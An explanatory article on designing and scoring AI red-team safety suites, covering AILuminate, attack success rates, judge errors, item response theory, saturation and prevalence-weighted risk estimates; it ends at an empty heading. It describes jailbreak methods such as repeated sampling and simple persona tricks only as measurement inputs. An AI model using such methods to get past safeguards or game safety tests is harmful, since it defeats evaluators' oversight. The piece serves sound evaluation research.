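# Choosing AI safety test items to separate models or to estimate real-world risk

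## What a safety test score can tell a user

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find out whether it will produce harmful output. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, this mostly involves writing prompts that ask for something the model should refuse, such as instructions for a weapon, and examining the response. Red teamers traditionally did this to learn what kinds of failure exist. Increasingly, they also gather prompts into a fixed collection, called a red-team suite, run it on different models and publish a score for each. Each test case in the suite is called an item. An item is usually a prompt, sometimes a longer task, and includes a rule for judging whether the response is safe.

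Developers publish safety test scores in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and buyers and regulators read them there. Testers rarely mean a score of 97% safe as a forecast of three bad answers in every hundred, although it looks like one. The score is a percentage of the test items, so what it measures depends on which items somebody chose and why.

### How testers build and run a suite

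AILuminate, a test suite from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a convenient example because its makers documented nearly every step. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a written standard that lists 12 hazard categories, from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and unqualified medical advice, and states what a response in each category may and may not contain. Three contractors then supplied the prompts. The official set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per hazard, split evenly between an imagined user who asks directly for the harmful thing and one who knows a little about AI safety and tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be a researcher. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

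Software sends each prompt to the model and passes the response to an ensemble of language models that acts as the judge. People check only a small share of its verdicts. The score is the percentage of responses that the judge marks as violating the standard. MLCommons converts this percentage into one of five grades. "Excellent" has a fixed threshold of 0.1% of responses. The other four grades depend on a comparison with a reference system, the weaker of the two best-scoring small open models. A model earns "Very Good" if its violation rate is at most half the reference's, and "Poor" if it is at least three times the reference's.

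Many other suites add a jailbreak to each harmful request, such as a rewording or a string of odd characters, that gets a model to comply where it would normally refuse. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, covers single harmful requests, longer conversations, and harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The harmless questions are included because a model that refuses every sensitive question would otherwise look perfectly robust, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming as measurement, explains.

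A suite's selection rule determines which candidate items enter it. AILuminate used the same quota for every hazard. The Stanford chapter recommends that testers decide in advance on the attack categories, a minimum number of items for each, the intended range of difficulty and the scoring criteria. Testers must still choose between variety and difficulty, because five experts with ten hours each will produce harder attacks, but of fewer kinds, than fifty testers with an hour each.

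### From responses to a rate

The two most common summary figures are the pass rate, which is the share of items with a safe response, and the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals for which the test obtained an unsafe response. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found the attack success rate in 66 of them.

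The word "goals" in that definition matters because a tester may make many attempts at one goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. The method that scored 89% had drawn 392 responses per goal and kept the most promising, while the other had drawn only one. If a prompt has a 1% chance of working on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues then took plain harmful prompts with no jailbreak, sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at a very random setting, and reached a success rate of 83%.

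The reported success rate also depends on the judge. Wan and colleagues gave identical responses to eight automated judges. For the same 520 responses from Llama 3, the success rate was 1.9% according to one judge and 7.7% according to another. The first mostly missed fake news and fake reviews, while the second repeatedly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. These two judges also disagreed about whether Llama 3 was more vulnerable than Llama 2, whereas a human reader found little difference. Because there was only one human reader, those labels are not a gold standard, but the disagreement between the judges doesn't depend on them.

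A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still make one look less safe than the other when both fail equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each fail half the time and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one model and mostly missed failures on the other, the measured failure rates can be 60% and 46%.

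These examples all raise the question of the estimand, the quantity in the world that a score is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate has a definite estimand only when the testers have specified what counts as success, the conditions of the attack, and the distribution of harmful goals. If that distribution changes, the same model has a different true rate, even though nobody has made an error. In practice, the rule for selecting test items sets the distribution, and it sometimes admits items that do not belong. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on adult dating apps, so a helpful answer counted as a safety failure.

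### Ranking models, finding failures, estimating risk

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to decide first why they are testing, because the purpose shapes every later choice. The guidance mainly covers capability tests and excludes red teaming, but this advice fits red-team suites at least as well, because people use them for three quite different purposes.

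A bank choosing a customer-service assistant from four candidate models needs a ranking. The safety research organisation FAR.AI produces this kind of ranking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its test of four leading models under identical conditions, which ranks them by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The useful items for a ranking are those on which models differ. Item response theory, the statistical theory of tests, makes this idea precise.

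A developer a week from release must decide whether to hold the model back and repair a safeguard, and one reproducible failure can be enough to settle that. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from most of their criticism because it doesn't require estimating a rate. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that intensive automated red teaming had found universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across many requests, and that it had improved its safeguards' coverage of them for GPT-5.6. A rate from such a search depends a good deal on how persistent the searchers are. In a pilot study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automated refinement.

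A health insurer deciding whether to launch a chatbot for two million members needs an estimate of deployment risk, the expected harm from the model in use. This risk depends on the prevalence of each situation, how often the model fails in it, and the severity of the failure. Prevalence is the share of real use that falls into a given category of request or failure, and severity is the amount of harm that one failure does. A test suite can support such an estimate only if it has good risk coverage, which means that it includes the situations that make up the deployment risk. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the simplest form of the calculation, multiplying the number of queries by the probability of failure, and points out that models with comparable benchmark scores may differ tenfold or more in expected failures at scale.

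A safety test can miss rare kinds of prompt that a model will receive in deployment, because deployment involves far more prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers a kind of prompt so rare that a test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a broader "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour afterwards, and cites error-prone models whose benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable ones.

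Test suites sometimes combine the three uses. Ghosh and colleagues intend AILuminate's overall grade to help non-specialists decide whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. Grades relative to a reference system suit buyers, who need a ranking, but deciding whether to permit use requires an estimate of risk. Ghosh and colleagues define risk as a combination of probability and severity, and state that their hazard categories were not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm. Equal quotas for each category are also poorly suited to estimating that risk, because people probably ask chatbots about their health more often than about nerve gas.

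### Five items and four models

A small invented example shows how the uses come apart. Four models, A to D, face five items.

| Item | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks outright how to build a bomb | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2. Asks for a phishing email "for staff training" | safe | safe | safe | unsafe |
| 3. Asks for a damaging lie about a living person | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
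| 4. Asks for help with stalking, over several turns | safe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 5. Hints at despair, then asks about painkiller doses | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| **Pass rate, all five items** | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| **Pass rate, items 2 to 4 only** | 100% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Every model passes item 1 and fails item 5, so removing these items doesn't change the order, which is A, B, C, D. A tester who wants a clear ranking has good reason to drop both. The score spread, which is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, then grows from 60 points to 100. But dropping them also gives model A a perfect score and removes from the results the one failure that all four models share.

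The ranking may be of little use to the insurer. Suppose that the situation in item 5 comes up in one conversation in a thousand, each of the others comes up in one in a hundred thousand, and the models always behave as they did in the test. In a million conversations, model A fails 1,000 times and model D 1,030 times. Their scores are 80% and 20%, but D fails only 3% more often because item 5 accounts for nearly all the failures. Choosing A over D is still correct, but it matters much less than deciding whether to launch any of the four. Differences in severity can make the ranking useful again. If one failure on item 4 did a hundred times the harm of one on item 5, model A would carry about half the risk of each of the other three.

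Item 1 is also useful to the insurer because it gives evidence that the models handle one severe hazard, at least when the user asks plainly. If a later version began to fail on that hazard, a suite without the item would not detect the failure.

### When a suite stops separating models

A suite in which every item resembled item 1 would be saturated, meaning that nearly all current models would score close to the maximum and the suite would no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation more strictly. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be near the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation. Five copies of item 5 would produce stagnation, because every model would score zero.

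To measure how much a benchmark has lost its ability to separate the top models, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. They convert this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. An index of 0.7, their threshold for high saturation, corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 reached that threshold. These were general benchmarks rather than safety suites, and the count depends on how much precision large test sets are assumed to add. Under a different assumption, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, although their ranking by the index changed little.

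Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation is not bad in itself, since it may mean that models have mastered the task. For a safety suite, that would be good news and useful to a deployer. But a developer can't measure further progress with a saturated test, and so has a strong incentive to introduce harder items. OpenAI replaced its older tests of disallowed content with harder ones when they became relatively saturated, and its system card for GPT-5.6 warns that error rates on the new tests do not represent average production traffic.

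Selecting items for score spread would remove items 1 and 5 from the example. Selecting for striking failures would discard item 1, keep item 5 and add similar items until every model appeared to fail most of the time. Both rules make the suite less representative of the mix of situations that users bring to a model. The resulting error could still be small if the discarded items resemble the ones that remain, and testers might be able to correct it if they recorded enough about the selection. The remaining questions are whether choosing items to rank models or to expose failures makes the score a worse estimate of deployment risk, how large the error is, and whether anyone can correct it afterwards.

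## How item response theory chooses informative items

Item response theory is the branch of statistics that examination boards use to choose test questions. It explains each response by one property of the test-taker, called ability, and a few properties of the question. In AI safety testing, the test-takers are models, the questions are red-team items, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted the theory to eight safety benchmarks, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted it to six. Both research groups wanted short tests that would give nearly the same results as the full ones, so they had to find the items that tell models apart.

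### The two-parameter model

Both groups used the two-parameter logistic model:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the probability that a model responds safely to an item. θ (theta) is the model's ability, which here means its general tendency to respond safely. The item has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a probability.

When a model's ability equals the item's difficulty, P is 50%. Discrimination, a, determines how steeply P rises around that point. If a = 2, a model one unit above the item's difficulty responds safely 88% of the time, and a model one unit below, 12% of the time. If a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item is much less useful for telling which model is safer.

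Allan Birnbaum set out this model in a 1968 textbook chapter, *Some Latent Trait Models*. It also assumes local independence, meaning that among AI models of equal ability, the response to one item doesn't help predict the response to another. Safety suites can easily break this assumption. If forty items apply the same jailbreak to different requests, a model vulnerable to the jailbreak will tend to fail all forty, and the responses will provide less evidence than the formula implies.

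Birnbaum also showed that, under the model, a single weighted sum contains all the information about ability in the responses. Each safe response adds its item's discrimination to the sum, so an item with a = 2 counts four times as much as one with a = 0.5. The weights don't depend on difficulty, prevalence or severity, so a request for a nerve agent counts as much as a request for an insulting poem if the two items have the same discrimination.

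### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much one response to an item helps to pin down a model's ability. In the two-parameter model it is:

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The signal is the rate at which P changes with ability, aP(1 − P). The noise is the variance of a single safe-or-unsafe response, P(1 − P). The formula divides the square of the signal by the noise, which gives a²P(1 − P).

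Take a model of average ability, θ = 0, and items that all have a = 2.

| Difficulty b | Chance of a safe response | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 99.97% | 0.0013 |
| −1 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.0013 |

Almost every model passes the item with b = −4 and fails the item with b = 4. The formula gives both items the same value because P(1 − P) doesn't change when P and 1 − P are swapped. A tester learns almost nothing about a model's ability from a response they already expected, whether it is a pass or a fail. Treating the two items alike is right for ranking models, since neither item separates them. But the items have opposite implications for deployment risk, because the first represents a situation that models nearly always handle and the second represents a situation that nearly always ends in failure.

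Under local independence, the information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Four items with information 1 give a standard error of about 0.5, and a hundred such items give about 0.1. It would take about 750 items like those at either end of the table to match one item from the middle, so a tester with a limited budget will leave out the items at the ends.

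### Fitting the model to responses

The tester must first estimate a and b for every candidate item. This requires a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, in which 1 marks a safe response and 0 an unsafe one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per model and item, from up to 192 models on 5,255 items. They dropped responses that the automated judge failed to score and items on which every model received the same verdict.

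Software then searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed table most probable. All three are unknown at the start, so Birnbaum proposed estimating them in rounds. The tester roughly estimates abilities from the models' raw scores, finds the item parameters that best fit them, uses those parameters to improve the ability estimates, and repeats until the estimates barely change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a later method, which estimates the item parameters by averaging over an assumed bell curve of abilities and then finds each model's most probable ability.

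Estimating discrimination is harder for language models than for exams. Birnbaum reports an early application with 3,000 examinees and 90 items, whereas safety researchers have at most a few hundred models and thousands of items. With so few models, some items will perfectly separate stronger models from weaker ones by chance, and the best-fitting discrimination for such an item is infinite. Researchers therefore add priors, which are assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards the ordinary range.

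To check whether priors help, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and measured the same items' discrimination in the other. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 38% of their discrimination without priors and 76% with them, so some of the apparent discrimination was due to chance even with priors. Selecting for high discrimination also favours items that scored high by chance, so testers should evaluate a short test on models that weren't used to choose its items.

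### Fixed short tests and adaptive tests

Once the parameters are estimated, a tester can build a fixed short test, which gives every model the same items. The simplest rule in Spagliardi and colleagues adds up each item's information over all the models used for fitting and keeps the items with the highest totals. This can produce a test with many items of the same difficulty, near the ability level of most models. A more careful rule adds items one by one, each time choosing the one that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. An extra item reduces error most where the existing items measure poorly, so this rule selects items with a wider spread of difficulty. A variant divides the items into four equal groups by difficulty and takes items from each group in turn.

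Adaptive testing, which many computerised exams use, chooses each item based on the model's earlier responses. The software starts by assuming the model has average ability, θ = 0. It gives the model the item that is most informative at that ability, records whether the response is safe, and updates the ability estimate. It repeats these steps with the remaining items, using the latest estimate each time, until it has given a set number of items.

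Suppose that every item has a = 2 and that the software starts from a bell curve of abilities with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first item has b = 0. If the model responds safely, its most probable ability rises to 0.52 and the standard error falls from 1 to 0.75. The software then looks for an item with a difficulty near 0.52 and selects one with b = 0.5. If the model fails this item, the ability estimate drops to 0.16 and the standard error to 0.59. The next item will have a difficulty close to 0.16, and each further response moves the estimate by less.

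An adaptive test gives a very safe model the hardest items in the bank and does not normally return to the easy ones, because their results are so predictable. For a model with θ = 2, the predicted chance of failing an item with b = −4 is about six in a million. If extra training has broken the safeguard that this item tests, the prediction is wrong, and the adaptive test will probably end without detecting the failure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe a statistic that flags models that fail easy items while passing hard ones, but it works only if the test includes some easy items.

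Both groups judged their short tests by how well they reproduced full benchmark results for models not used in the fitting. Spagliardi and colleagues compared model rankings, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues prioritized matching the score itself. About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to approximate some benchmarks, so a developer who wants to test every week could run far fewer items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that reproducing a benchmark's results doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment, or that the same items will stay informative for future models.

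### Difficulty depends on the models

An item's difficulty is measured on the same scale as ability, θ, which has no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling both while halving every discrimination. Researchers therefore set the scale by convention, usually by giving the tested models an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Under that convention, an item's difficulty depends on which models were tested, and a difficulty of 4 means four standard deviations above their average ability.

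Suppose an item has difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 2 on a scale set by older models. A typical older model responds safely 12% of the time. A newer generation has an average ability of 3 on the same scale, with half the spread, and a typical newer model responds safely 98% of the time. If a tester refits the item using only the newer models, its difficulty becomes −4 and its discrimination 1. The item was hard and useful for the older models, but it is now too easy to help much in separating the newer ones, even though its wording hasn't changed.

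In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a gap of this size in 11 general-capability benchmarks. The difficulty of the hardest items rarely exceeded 1, while the strongest models had estimated abilities well above 3.

In that example the two sets of parameters can at least be converted into each other, because the same model of the responses holds for both generations. Supporters of the theory have long regarded this as its main attraction. *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement* requires that an item's calibration not depend on which people happened to take it. Woodson pointed out in *Classical Test Theory and Criterion-Referenced Scales* that older statistics, such as the percentage of test-takers who pass, fail this requirement badly.

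There is good reason to doubt that conversion will work for language models, because developers may train a new model against a known jailbreak. The model may then pass items that used to be hard while still failing some that used to be easier. Conversion changes only the zero and unit of the scale, so it cannot correct for a change in the order of item difficulty. Spagliardi and colleagues accordingly describe their parameters as "specific to the evaluated model population" and advise against reading them as intrinsic properties of the items.

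Removing the items on which all models agree is an extreme case of the same dependence. One reason to remove them is that they have no finite difficulty estimate. The best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity if every model passes the item and plus infinity if every model fails it. Removing them also leaves the ranking unchanged, since an item with the same result for every model adds the same amount to every score.

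But trimming also removes the failures that all the models share, as the example with five items and four models showed. A tester can easily avoid this loss by publishing the discarded items, along with how many of them every model passed and how many every model failed. Readers can then calculate the full scores of the models already tested, but someone still has to run the discarded items on any new model.

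### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced tests

Educational testers argued about much the same problem decades before language models existed. According to *Educational Measurement* (2026), much early large-scale testing selected people for the armed forces and industry, so it focused on differences between individuals. Such tests are norm-referenced, which means a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with other people's scores. A question that every candidate answers correctly doesn't help testers choose among them.

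The psychologist Robert Glaser had used such methods on trainees for bomber crews during the Second World War, according to ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*. In a short 1963 article, he questioned whether they suited cases where teaching had succeeded. If every trainee has learned the job, a test built to spread the trainees out will either fail or separate them on something unimportant. Glaser proposed criterion-referenced tests, which compare each person with a fixed standard. Dziuban and Vickery (1973), in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, describe the underlying idea as a continuum from no proficiency to perfect performance, on which a person's position doesn't depend on how others do.

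Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, separates two ideas in Glaser's article, an absolute standard and a detailed specification of the behaviour that the test covers. Later writers stressed one or the other. According to *Criterion-Referenced Tests* (1972), the definitions had come to differ so much that the same test could count as norm-referenced under one and criterion-referenced under another. AILuminate's grades similarly mix the two approaches, since "Excellent" has a fixed threshold and the lower grades depend on comparison with other models.

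In a 1969 paper, James Popham and T. R. Husek applied Glaser's idea to choosing test items. They argued that scores on a criterion-referenced test don't need to vary. If an item represents an important part of the standard, it should stay in the test even when everyone passes it. On this view, a safety suite should keep its plain request for bomb-making instructions for as long as people can make that request.

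Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, called this position an error because it judges items by the statistics of one sample. An item that today's candidates all pass may still separate them from candidates who haven't had the training. But an item that nobody in the range of interest could fail measures nothing. Birnbaum also argues mathematically that an item does not measure ability if the chance of passing it is the same at every ability level.

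The objection is correct about measuring ability (θ), but a deployer needs to know how often models fail. If all models, strong and weak, fail an item 30% of the time, the item provides no information about θ, but it still shows that the situation it represents goes wrong 30% of the time. A criterion-referenced score estimates how much of a specified domain the test-taker has mastered, so a failure shared by all models counts as much as any other. The score estimates risk only if the specification also covers prevalence and severity.

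In criterion-referenced testing, discrimination is easier to justify as a check for faulty items. If strong candidates fail a question more often than weak ones, the answer key is probably wrong or the wording is ambiguous. Popham and Husek accepted this use and wanted testers to examine such questions whatever the purpose of the test. In a safety suite, the judge may be at fault. A judge that flags any refusal containing the word "bomb" will penalize a careful model that explains why it won't help, and the affected items will tend to have low or negative discrimination.

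Testers who rely on this check need to look at the raw responses, because the priors that Spagliardi and colleagues use force every discrimination to be positive. A reversed item will therefore look merely uninformative in the fitted model. Testers can find reversed items by comparing the models' results on each item with their scores on all the others.

Even then, the check detects only disagreement with the rest of the suite. The harmless question about adult dating apps in one set of harmful prompts would probably pass. A model that refuses everything sensitive will refuse that question and also score well on the harmful items, so the faulty item will appear to discriminate well, and someone has to read the items to catch it.

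### The attenuation paradox

The psychologist Jane Loevinger showed in 1954 that sharper items can make a ranking worse, and called this the attenuation paradox. In her terms, a test's reliability is the consistency of its scores, and its validity is how closely the scores follow the ability the test is supposed to measure. Testers had treated reliability as simply good, but Loevinger pointed out that beyond a certain level, more reliability can mean less validity.

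In a small example, ten items all have b = 0, and four models have abilities of −2, −0.2, 0.2 and 2. If a = 1, the models will pass about 1.2, 4.5, 5.5 and 8.8 items on average, which reflects their abilities fairly well. If a = 50, they will pass 0, 0, 10 and 10. The scores are now more spread out and almost perfectly repeatable, but they no longer distinguish a model barely above average from one far above it. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, quotes two earlier psychometricians who had seen the problem. Harold Gulliksen noted in 1945 that test variance is greatest when half the candidates score zero and the other half score full marks. A year later, Ledyard Tucker asked whether such a split was really the best a test could do.

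The problem arises when highly discriminating items all have the same difficulty. Three items with a = 50 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 would put all four models in the right order, with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Birnbaum treats this as the limiting case of "perfect scaling", in which each item separates everyone above a point on the ability scale from everyone below it. Adaptive testing avoids most of the paradox because it adjusts item difficulty as the ability estimate changes. A fixed test made up of the items with the highest total information is more vulnerable to it, as is a red-team suite built from many versions of one strong jailbreak.

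Frederic Lord, who developed much of modern test theory, agreed in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* (1954) that the paradox remains when testers use a suitable measure of validity. But he found that it applies to a narrower range of cases and matters less in ordinary exams than his colleagues supposed. Others accepted the theory but did not change their practice. According to Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, Tucker still considered it safer for items to be too reliable than not reliable enough.

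Lord argued that how well a test discriminates for a specified decision about a specified candidate is more fundamental than any single validity figure for a whole group. A developer who will release a model only if its ability (θ) exceeds 2 should choose items that are informative at 2, even if most existing models lie near 0. With discrimination a = 2, an item of difficulty b = 2 has information 1 at the threshold, while an item with b = 0 has only 0.07. Choosing items this way makes item response theory useful for pass-or-fail decisions as well as ranking. The decision still concerns θ, so the developer needs separate evidence that a model above the threshold does acceptably little harm.

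### Keeping required topics in the test

Item information does not account for subject matter. If phishing items discriminate more sharply than self-harm items, an adaptive test may give a model twenty items on phishing and none on self-harm. Exam boards met this problem early, because a mathematics test with no geometry is unacceptable however precise the score. They solved it with content constraints, rules the selection software must follow when choosing informative items.

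A simple version sets a quota for each topic. Before each item, the software finds the topic furthest below its quota and picks the most informative unused item from it. Wim van der Linden's "shadow test" method can handle many requirements at once. Before each item, the software drafts a new complete test that meets all the requirements and includes the items already given. It then gives the most informative unused item in that draft. For a red-team suite, the requirements could come from the kind of specification Stanford AIMS Lab recommends, which sets a minimum number of items for each attack category.

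Constraints reduce precision, though often only modestly. Suppose an adaptive test has 24 items, each with information 1, and starts from the same bell curve as before. Its final standard error is 0.20. If quotas force half the items to come from topics where the best available item has information of only 0.25, the standard error rises to 0.25. Nine more items with information 1 would recover the lost precision. A buyer who would otherwise have no evidence about self-harm should usually accept the larger error.

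Quotas guarantee that a topic appears, but within each topic the software still tends to select items that the model has an even chance of passing. The selected self-harm items will be borderline cases, so the model will score closer to 50% on them than it would in ordinary conversations about self-harm. Adding difficulty bands, as Spagliardi and colleagues do for their fixed tests, restores some easy and hard items. Constraints cannot restore items that the tester deleted before fitting because every model failed them.

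## When a selected set of items can still estimate risk

A model's deployment risk is a sum over the categories of situation that it will meet in use:

risk = Σ (prevalence × failure rate × severity)

A test suite measures only the failure rate. Prevalence has to come from records or forecasts of use, and severity from evidence about what happens after a bad response. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) describes multiplying likelihood by severity as common in risk management. The formula above does the same, but splits likelihood into prevalence and failure rate.

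Severity includes the chance that a failure does any harm at all. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposal for evaluating whole AI systems, treats that chance as a separate factor. It multiplies the probability of failure, the probability that a failure leads to harm, and the expected severity of the harm. For example, a customer-service agent might mistakenly approve a $50,000 refund, but no money moves if the payment system rejects anything over $500. Srivastava calls for separate evidence for each factor, including tests of whether the controls work after the model has failed. A red-team suite usually covers only the first factor. The formula also leaves out harm from a system that works as intended.

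### How the mix of items can reverse a ranking

Suppose 95% of the requests a model receives are everyday ones and 5% are adversarial, meaning the user is trying to get harmful output. Model A fails on 2% of everyday requests and 10% of adversarial ones. Model B fails on 1% of everyday requests and 25% of adversarial ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in real use (5% adversarial) | 2.4% | 2.2% |
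| Failure rate on a suite that is 90% adversarial | 9.2% | 22.6% |
| Risk in real use if adversarial failures are ten times as severe | 0.069 | 0.1345 |

Model A's failure rate in real use is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%. If all failures are equally severe, B is slightly safer. A looks more than twice as safe on the suite, even though every response is scored correctly. If adversarial failures do ten times the harm of everyday ones, A is the safer model.

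The choice between A and B is close, and it depends on how many requests are adversarial and how much harm each kind of failure does, neither of which the suite measures. If adversarial and everyday failures are equally harmful, B is safer as long as fewer than 6.25% of requests are adversarial. If 5% are adversarial, A becomes safer once an adversarial failure does about 1.3 times the harm of an everyday one. To repeat this calculation with their own figures, buyers need the failure rate for each category, not just the overall score.

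The same thing can happen with real models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) weights the rates at which older models refused harmful requests by how often each category appears in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 85% of requests for violent or extremist content and 81% of requests for sexual content. But the paper estimates that the model would comply with sexual requests about ten times as often as with violent or extremist ones, because users make many more of them.

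This weighting can change how models rank on the total, although Yu and colleagues write that it preserves the ranking. It does preserve the ranking within each category. Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of harmful requests and Llama 3 8B refused 83%, averaged equally over the paper's four categories. With the prevalence weights, Opus would comply with a harmful request in about 2.0% of all queries and Llama in about 1.4%, because Opus refused fewer sexual requests. Opus would again rank as safer if a failure in the other three categories does more than about 15 times as much harm as a failure on a sexual request. These weighted figures are rough because WildChat's users aren't a representative sample.

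### What a score is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a general framework for such cases. They want red teamers to write down a probabilistic threat model before testing, which specifies the success criteria, attack conditions and distribution of goals. The estimand is then the probability that an attack succeeds on a goal drawn from that distribution. In the example, 2.4% and 9.2% are both correct for model A, but for different distributions of requests.

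A comparison of two success rates must then have both conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate its absence with a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison still wouldn't make sense. Measurement validity means that the prompts and the judge measure the estimands accurately.

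Comparisons between hazards often fail the coherence requirement. If a model fails 40% of the items on adult content and 10% of those on hate speech, it may be weaker on adult content, or the adult-content items may be harder, because nobody has calibrated the two sets against each other. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the comparison makes sense if both sets come from the harmful prompts that real users send, since the rates then describe how the system behaves in use.

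The success criteria matter just as much. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* collected 9,000 responses from each model to 90 prompts. GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6% of the time and Gemma almost never did, but Gemma failed to refuse 14% of the time, considerably more often than GPT-OSS. Counting gibberish as a failure therefore changes the ratio between the two models' failure rates. Whether to count it depends on the deployment, because gibberish is a nuisance in a chatbot but could be dangerous in a system that passes instructions to nurses.

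Testers can correct for an imperfect judge if they know its error rates. The rate that the judge reports is:

reported rate = t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here t is the share of real failures the judge catches, and f is the share of safe responses it wrongly flags. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example of two equally unsafe models, the measured rates of 60% and 46% imply that the judge had t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on one model and t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the other. Solving for the true rate gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) and (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16), both 50%. To learn t and f for each model, people have to label a sample of its responses.

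### Correcting the mix with weights

The simplest way to correct for a badly mixed suite is to weight the categories. The tester calculates a failure rate for each category, then combines the rates using each category's share of real use instead of its share of the suite. This brings model A's overall failure rate from 9.2% back to 2.4%. Weighting works only if the items within each category are a fair sample of that category.

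Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. In a suite of 1,000 items with only 100 everyday requests, those 100 now carry 95% of the weight. Model A's weighted estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is far too large to detect a 0.2-point difference from model B. Even with random samples of real requests, a tester would need almost 90,000 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

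A more flexible repair weights each failure by one divided by the item's inclusion probability, the known chance that the item had of entering the suite. Survey statisticians call this method the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A failure on an item with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times when the item is selected, so it counts once on average across possible selections. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) uses the method to shrink a large test set for language models. It states that every inclusion probability must be known and above zero, and that the model's response to an item must not depend on which other items are in the sample.

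Suppose a developer has 10,000 logged prompts and software flags 400 of them as risky. The tester includes each flagged prompt with probability 1/2 and each unflagged prompt with probability 1/48, which gives about 200 of each. The model fails on 60 of the flagged prompts in the test and 2 of the unflagged ones. The raw failure rate is 62 in 400, or 15.5%. The weighted estimate is 60 × 2 + 2 × 48 = 216 failures in 10,000 prompts, or 2.2%. One more failure on an unflagged prompt would add almost half a point to this estimate, so the tester might want to include more unflagged prompts.

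A tester can thus favour likely failures and still get an unbiased estimate of risk, and a more precise one. *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (2026) explains that variance is lowest when the inclusion probabilities are proportional to the quantity being measured, and that an easily computed proxy for that quantity is good enough in practice. For a safety suite, that quantity is each item's expected harm, so the tester should favour items where failure is both likely and severe, and record each item's inclusion probability.

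### Active testing and importance sampling

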